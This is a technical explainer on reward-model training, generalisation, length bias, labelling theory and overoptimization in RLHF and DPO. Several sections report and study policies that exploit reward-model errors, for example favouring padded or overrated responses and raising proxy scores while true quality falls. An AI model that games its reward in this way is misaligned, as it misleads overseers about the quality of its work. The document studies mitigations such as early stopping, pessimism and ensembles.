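The way a model calculates its reward also affects how it generalises. The implicit reward in DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can rank responses, as a separate, explicit reward model can. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

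The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens as well as on the hidden representation. Raising the probability of one word in a given position takes probability away from its alternatives, including synonyms. A label can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model gets exactly 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training. An explicit model can do better if its representations separate good responses from bad ones.

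They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, without fixing the representations.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
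| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, but implicit ones did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave this exception largely unexplained.

A rival explanation for the implicit models' weakness is that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model, but produced none. Learning to recognise good responses evidently doesn't require learning to write them. But ranking accuracy is only one measure of a training method, so these results don't establish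 that DPO always produces a worse policy than RLHF.

### Length as a shortcut

When several features could explain the labels, a reward model may learn the easiest one. Length is easy to detect, and people often prefer longer answers because they contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model on three preference datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chat responses (RLCD).

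| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Its confidence stayed near zero on most comparisons throughout training, which suggests that it learned little from them. It became confident largely on examples where the longer answer won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

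Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policy trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave longer answers than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

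One remedy is to balance the data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing discarded some comparisons, which may account for part of that loss. On Stack, balancing also removed the correlation, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that judges preferred to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so an imbalance in the labels can't fully explain the correlation.

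More recent reward models still have problems with length, though not always the same ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. It compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions, in both ordinary and padded versions. Length affected all five models. The oldest design favoured padded solutions, while several newer models penalised padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. The models also used confidence as a shortcut, and prefacing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

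Other evidence suggests that length now matters less in ordinary comparisons. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Reward had a correlation of 0.31 with length, and the longest response scored highest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with Fein and colleagues' work, because a reward model can show a weak overall correlation with length and still make errors on answers that differ mainly in padding.

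Corrections for length can also remove a useful signal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two common corrections reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer response. It also argues that correcting one bias can shift optimization towards another. To separate length from quality, a developer needs comparisons in which the better response is shorter, and a small dataset may contain few of them.

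### Accuracy, labels and model size

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with up to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8 points. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and model size, so each additional point requires more comparisons than the last.

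The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues offer a later measurement on data from both projects.

| Reward model | Accuracy on summaries | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| T5-large, 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| T5-XL, 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| T5-XXL | 79.5% | 71.5% |

From the smallest model to T5-XL, each doubling in size added about 1.5 points on summaries but only 0.7 on helpfulness. The jump to T5-XXL is harder to interpret because that model came from a different pretraining run and the researchers trained only one copy of it.

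Noise in the labels limits how high these figures can go. Under the simple model of judge errors used earlier, the labels of Stiennon and colleagues are about 83% accurate, so a reward model that always identified the better summary would match only about 83% of them. T5-XXL matches the labels more often than two labellers agreed with each other, which was 72% of the time. This is possible because training on many labels averages out some individual errors.

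Much larger datasets now exist, but the gains from using them depend on what the test measures. *WorldPM* (2025) reports training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from public forums. More data and larger models consistently improved the detection of deceptive responses. Performance on questions with definite answers improved only in the larger models, and performance on subjective preferences showed no scaling trend. Training on the forum data first also helped models learn from smaller human datasets, including one with only 7,000 examples.

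More comparisons can't make up for low quality, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on almost all the popular open preference datasets, both individually and combined, and none outperformed a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

### An error bound for linear rewards

Held-out accuracy tests a reward model on comparisons like those it learned from. Theory can show what happens when a policy uses the model to choose among other responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. The features $\phi$ could be a language model's hidden representation, and the labels serve to estimate the weights $\theta^*$. With probability at least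 $1-\delta$, the usual maximum-likelihood fit, $\hat\theta$, satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}+\lambda B^2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of labelled comparisons |
| $d$ | Number of features whose weights need estimating |
| $\delta$ | Permitted chance that the bound fails |
| $B$ and $L$ | Maximum sizes of the weight vector and the feature vector |
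| $\gamma$ | $1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$, which falls as the possible rewards become larger |
| $\lambda$ | A positive constant that handles directions with little or no data ($I$ is the identity matrix) |
| $C$ | A fixed numerical constant |

If $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore, quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound, and quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles it. When the reward gap is $LB$, the Fisher information in one comparison is $p(1-p)$, which equals $\gamma$. Raising $LB$ from 2 to 4 reduces $\gamma$ from 0.105 to 0.018, so the same guarantee requires about 35 times as many labels.

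The left side measures error in an unusual way. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison $i$. Then

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared responses differed along each direction in feature space. The more they differed along a direction, the more an error in that direction counts. Suppose one feature is whether an answer cites a source, and no labelled pair differed on it. The weight on that feature could be completely wrong and the left side of the bound would still be small. So the bound guarantees accuracy on comparisons like those in the dataset, but not on every response that a policy might find.

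### Why a cautious policy can succeed

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset. A simpler example with three responses shows how this can happen. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and C is 1 point worse than B. The dataset contains thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the plain fit gives C the largest lead over B that the model allows, and the policy chooses C no matter how many more times A and B are compared.

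The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues keeps every set of weights that lies within the error bound. It calculates each policy's reward under the least favourable of these weights, then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In the example, C could be much better or much worse than B, so its worst case is poor. A's lead over B is well established, so the pessimistic policy chooses A. Its expected shortfall from the best policy, $\pi^*$, is at most

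$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|_2$$

The first factor is the earlier error bound. The second measures coverage, meaning how well the labelled comparisons represent the features of the best responses. The reference vector $v$ is the baseline for measuring those features, and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of policies. A good choice of $v$ is a feature vector common in the data. The coverage factor is small if the dataset has many comparisons along the directions that separate the best responses from $v$.

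Covering the best responses is enough, so the dataset can omit some bad ones. But if C had been the best response, the pessimistic policy would probably have rejected it for lack of evidence.

Developers can't directly apply this method to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF provides some of the same caution. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty is an imperfect substitute, because the labelled responses often come from models other than the reference policy. A policy can then stay close to its reference and still produce responses that the labels barely cover.

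### Collecting labels as the policy improves

Developers can improve coverage by collecting labels on on-policy data, meaning responses from the current policy. This works only if the policy sometimes produces the responses it needs to learn about. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and has them judged. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this method can fail even when there are only two possible responses, because it may never try the better one if the reference policy rarely produces it. In their example, every policy the method produces can remain substantially worse than the best policy for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$.

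Their alternative, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. This leaves more probability for unfamiliar responses. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a near-optimal policy without good initial coverage if the problem meets certain conditions that make exploration feasible.

### Why one-sided preferences are expensive

XPO still has trouble when one response is far better than another, because one-sided results carry little Fisher information. Estimating a reward gap of 10 as precisely as in the earlier examples takes about 550,000 labels, compared with 1,400 for a gap of 4.

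The problem arises even when the developer only wants to know which of two good responses is better. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 8 and 10, and the reference policy's answer has a reward of 0. Against the reference answer, A wins 99.97% of the time and B wins 99.995%. It would take tens of thousands of labels to tell from these results that B is better, but in a direct comparison, B beats A 88% of the time. XPO draws one response in each pair from the reference policy, so XPO's comparisons become less informative as the current policy improves.

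Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this problem through the theory. An error in an estimated preference probability translates into an error in reward of roughly

$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator shrinks almost exponentially as the reward gap grows, so earlier bounds on the number of labels needed for online RLHF grew exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the range of possible rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that existing methods that explore by favouring optimistic reward estimates can keep losing reward at a constant rate for an exponentially long time, so the exponential growth isn't just a product of loose analysis.

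Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy in stages against changing opponents. In the first stage, the current policy's responses are compared with those of the reference policy. Training uses the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that might beat the opponent often. The policy trained in each stage becomes the opponent in the next. Each stage needs to improve the reward by only a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ stages are enough to produce a strong opponent. Comparisons against that opponent can then distinguish good responses from the best ones.

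With probability at least $1-\delta$, SE-POPO finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward using a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from some logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. It also requires a small $\beta$ and a best policy whose KL divergence from the reference is bounded. An extension relaxes the linearity assumption.

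The theorem shows that exponential growth in $R_{\max}$ is avoidable, but it doesn't predict that fewer comparisons will be enough for moderate reward ranges. Ignoring constants and other factors, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than $e^{R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 21.

The measured gains were small. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, and another model supplied the preference labels. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, a batch version of online DPO. Its responses were also slightly longer than those of iterative DPO.

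### When greedy sampling is enough

Other recent theory suggests that neither pessimism nor an exploration bonus is always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that fits a preference model to the labels, calculates the best policy under that fit, and samples from it without adjusting for uncertainty. The method's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. With a fixed dataset that covers the best policy, the number of labels it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes twice as many labels, rather than four times as many as under $1/\varepsilon^2$.

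This result is compatible with the failure of the plain fit described by Zhu and colleagues because the two concern different goals. In the earlier work, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the goal, so the best policy always keeps some of the reference policy's variety. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this policy's probability for any response stays within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference probability. Samples from the reference policy therefore provide some coverage of everything the best policy might do.

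The proof also assumes that the true preference model is among a finite set of candidates. Limiting rewards to a range of 1 removes the problem of one-sided preferences, since under the Bradley–Terry model the best possible response then beats the worst only 73% of the time. A weak KL penalty is still a problem because, for general preference models, the bound on the total shortfall includes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

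## How far a policy can be trained on limited data

Training a policy against a reward model steers it toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of these responses are good, but others are overrated, and a reward model fitted to few comparisons overrates many. Early in training, the high-scoring responses are mostly good. Later, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

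### How the search goes wrong

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to search, draws $n$ responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest reward model score. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small proxy reward model picks answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
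| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but further sampling replaced it with wrong ones. The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because the larger sample still contains the earlier responses, but the gold score can rise or fall. The gold score is also fallible, since it is slightly higher for the pothole than for the sponge. It changes erratically on single questions, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then declines.

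Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}\mid \text{proxy}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

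If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any gain in proxy score reflects a gain in true reward. But true reward still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

The KL penalty determines how strongly the policy exploits such errors. The ideal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, so overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored responses, by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 148 at $\beta=0.2$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the gap between training on the true reward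 and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with $1/\beta$.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimization systematically. They plotted gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and found that two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

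The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly errors reduce it, with different values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the best gain and the distance at the peak. The researchers chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and the trend was regular enough to predict the peak score for a given model size.

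KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized a policy. Best-of-n has a KL of about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward at each KL for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to that limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) fell well short, which means that much of the policy's movement in ordinary training does not increase reward.

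Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out data from 0.693, the level of random guessing, to 0.686. Four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold score.

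The 2,000 figure may not apply to other models. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, which the researchers say contradicts some of their other results. The gold labels also contained no errors, so the threshold would probably be higher with human labels. $a$ and $b$ changed regularly with model size, but their relationship with the number of comparisons was too irregular to yield a law.

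### A law for labels and KL

Aouad and colleagues propose the missing law. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The number of labels or the KL budget, whichever is more restrictive, limits how far a policy can be trained. Increasing the other doesn't help, so a developer with many labels and a small KL budget gains nothing from more labels.

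The law comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant, so $p$ stands in for how well labels generalise from one prompt to another. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards and earns $\mu$ on average. For any policy that learns from the labels, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

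$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves. For the KL half, consider the reward $R$ of the chosen response. Under the starting policy, the choice is unrelated to the rewards, so for any $t>0$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, as for a normal variable. A standard inequality says that moving a distribution by a KL of $K$ can raise the average of any function $f$ to at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the original average of $e^f$. Taking $f=t(R-\mu)$ gives

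$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an ideally trained policy reaches this limit exactly when rewards are normal.

The data half counts responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about the others, whose expected reward stays at $\mu$. The policy therefore cannot do better, on average, than the best relevant response that somebody has judged. If $Z$ is that response's lead over $\mu$, or zero if none has a positive lead, then

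$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$, as before, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

This half of the proof would still work if every label gave the exact rewards of both responses. Returns diminish because the best of a set of random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

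To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which reveals their order. A policy can then draw a random subset of about $e^K$ relevant responses and choose the best. Its gain is at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. For large budgets, the upper bound is at most about $\sqrt2$ times this lower bound. With Bradley–Terry noise in the labels, the result has the same form but a different constant.

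The law suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. If $p$ were 1%, the data limit would match a budget of 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons (roughly the KL of best-of-35 sampling) and 8.7 nats for 300,000 (roughly that of best-of-16,000). Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so these figures only illustrate the scale. The theory explains a plateau better than a decline, because its attainability proof uses the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, and with such an estimate extra optimization does no harm on average.

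### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on their gold model's labels. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. On 128 new prompts, they used each reward model to select from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any sample size. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

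For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the peak score with $R^2=0.992$, compared with $0.571$ for a straight line in $M$. The table gives $R^2$ for four of the ten settings.

| Reward model and labels | Selection method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
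| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, error-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The plain $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest model when noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. Tests on individual prompts favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the two larger models with error-free labels.

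The two curves are hard to tell apart because both are nearly flat. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4, and only doubles $\log M$. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add 77% as much reward as the first under the square-root law and the same amount under the plain logarithm. In either case, the returns from buying more labels diminish steeply.

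These are also best-case scores, because the researchers used the gold model to find the sample size with the highest true reward, which a real developer cannot do. They did not test human preferences or train a policy with reinforcement learning. The gold scores they examined for four prompts also did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes.

The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. The judged responses are then ordinary draws from the pool, and the best of them improves slowly as more are judged. Developers trying to save on labels may instead use early labels to find promising responses and have those judged next, as in adaptive collection. The later responses are then better than ordinary draws, and the bound no longer applies.

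### When more training stops helping

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF improves with scale as pretraining does. They trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters and tested them mostly on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. In one experiment, they collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training. The reward rose steadily, but benchmark scores improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

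Those extra prompts had no human labels. They let the policy optimize further against the same reward model, which raises $K$ and leaves $M$ unchanged, so the law of Aouad and colleagues also predicts a plateau. The agreement is loose, because Hou and colleagues trained their reward model partly on whether answers were correct, and benchmark scores differ from a gold reward.

Sampling more responses per prompt also helped little. Before training, the policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks. PPO with four responses per prompt raised this to 52.3% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With sixteen responses, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%. On a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels.

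Adding prompts can reduce performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a noticeable drop when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model, but a stronger policy may simply start with less room to improve. Gao and colleagues also found that the larger of two policies gained less. Both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, so the larger one did not seem to exploit the reward model more.

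Adding data for the reward model helped more. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions and found that more training data improved the reward model's choices, and that for a fixed dataset size, new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, so a developer who only adds pairs to existing prompts might see even smaller gains than their curve suggests.

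### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be a poor training signal. PPO and similar methods sample responses and make those with above-average scores more likely. If a reward model scores three likely summaries 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, no score is far enough from the average to change the policy much, even if the ranking is perfect.

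Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with the reward variance, calculated over responses that the current policy is likely to produce:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the average variance to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. A second proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. Training this policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training it with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast, provided that model gives a high score to one good response.

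The researchers used an existing reward model as the ground truth and labelled all the data with it. They trained five reward models with different shares of on-policy data, and built another by compressing the ground-truth rewards without changing their order. They normalised the scores so that differences in units would not cause differences in variance. The table omits two of the trained models.

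| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model even improved the policy more than training on the true reward. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a learned reward, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

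After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A simple average of variance and overall accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold generally. High variance alone isn't enough. Among four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised the model's own score the most, but that model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

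The on-policy rows are the most useful for a developer with few labels. Labels on the policy's own responses produced a reward model that separated and ranked those responses better, even though it looked worse on other responses. A standard benchmark would have favoured the wrong reward model because it uses responses from other models. Best-of-n sampling avoids the variance problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking.

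### Stopping early

The simplest safeguard against overoptimization is to stop training before quality falls. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that with a single reward model and 25% of the labels reversed, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced final performance. A strong penalty limits the policy's real improvements as well as its false ones.

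Early stopping also requires developers to detect when the policy's quality peaks. The reward model's score keeps rising after that point, so they need fresh human judgements of intermediate policies, which use up part of a small labelling budget.

DPO has no separate reward model but still suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and finds that win rates follow the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't remove overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

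### Pessimism with several reward models

A KL penalty applies equally to all unfamiliar responses. Pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues applied to linear rewards, is more selective. As *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes, it lowers a response's reward only where the reward estimate is uncertain. With neural reward models, developers usually estimate uncertainty by training several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and checking where their scores differ.

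Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because one model badly overrates it. Its score is 2 under the worst-case rule and 1 under the weighted rule with $\lambda=0.5$, so the second response ranks higher under both.

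The ensembles had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were error-free and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The two pessimistic rules led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean still led to it when the labels were noisy.

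Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and their benefit added to that of collecting more comparisons. Developers who can't buy more labels can still use an ensemble to reduce overoptimization with the ones they have.

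To make ensembles more efficient, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared model and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to the implicit rewards of several DPO models. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles might also speed up learning, since one member may separate responses that another scores almost equally.

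### Errors that every reward model shares

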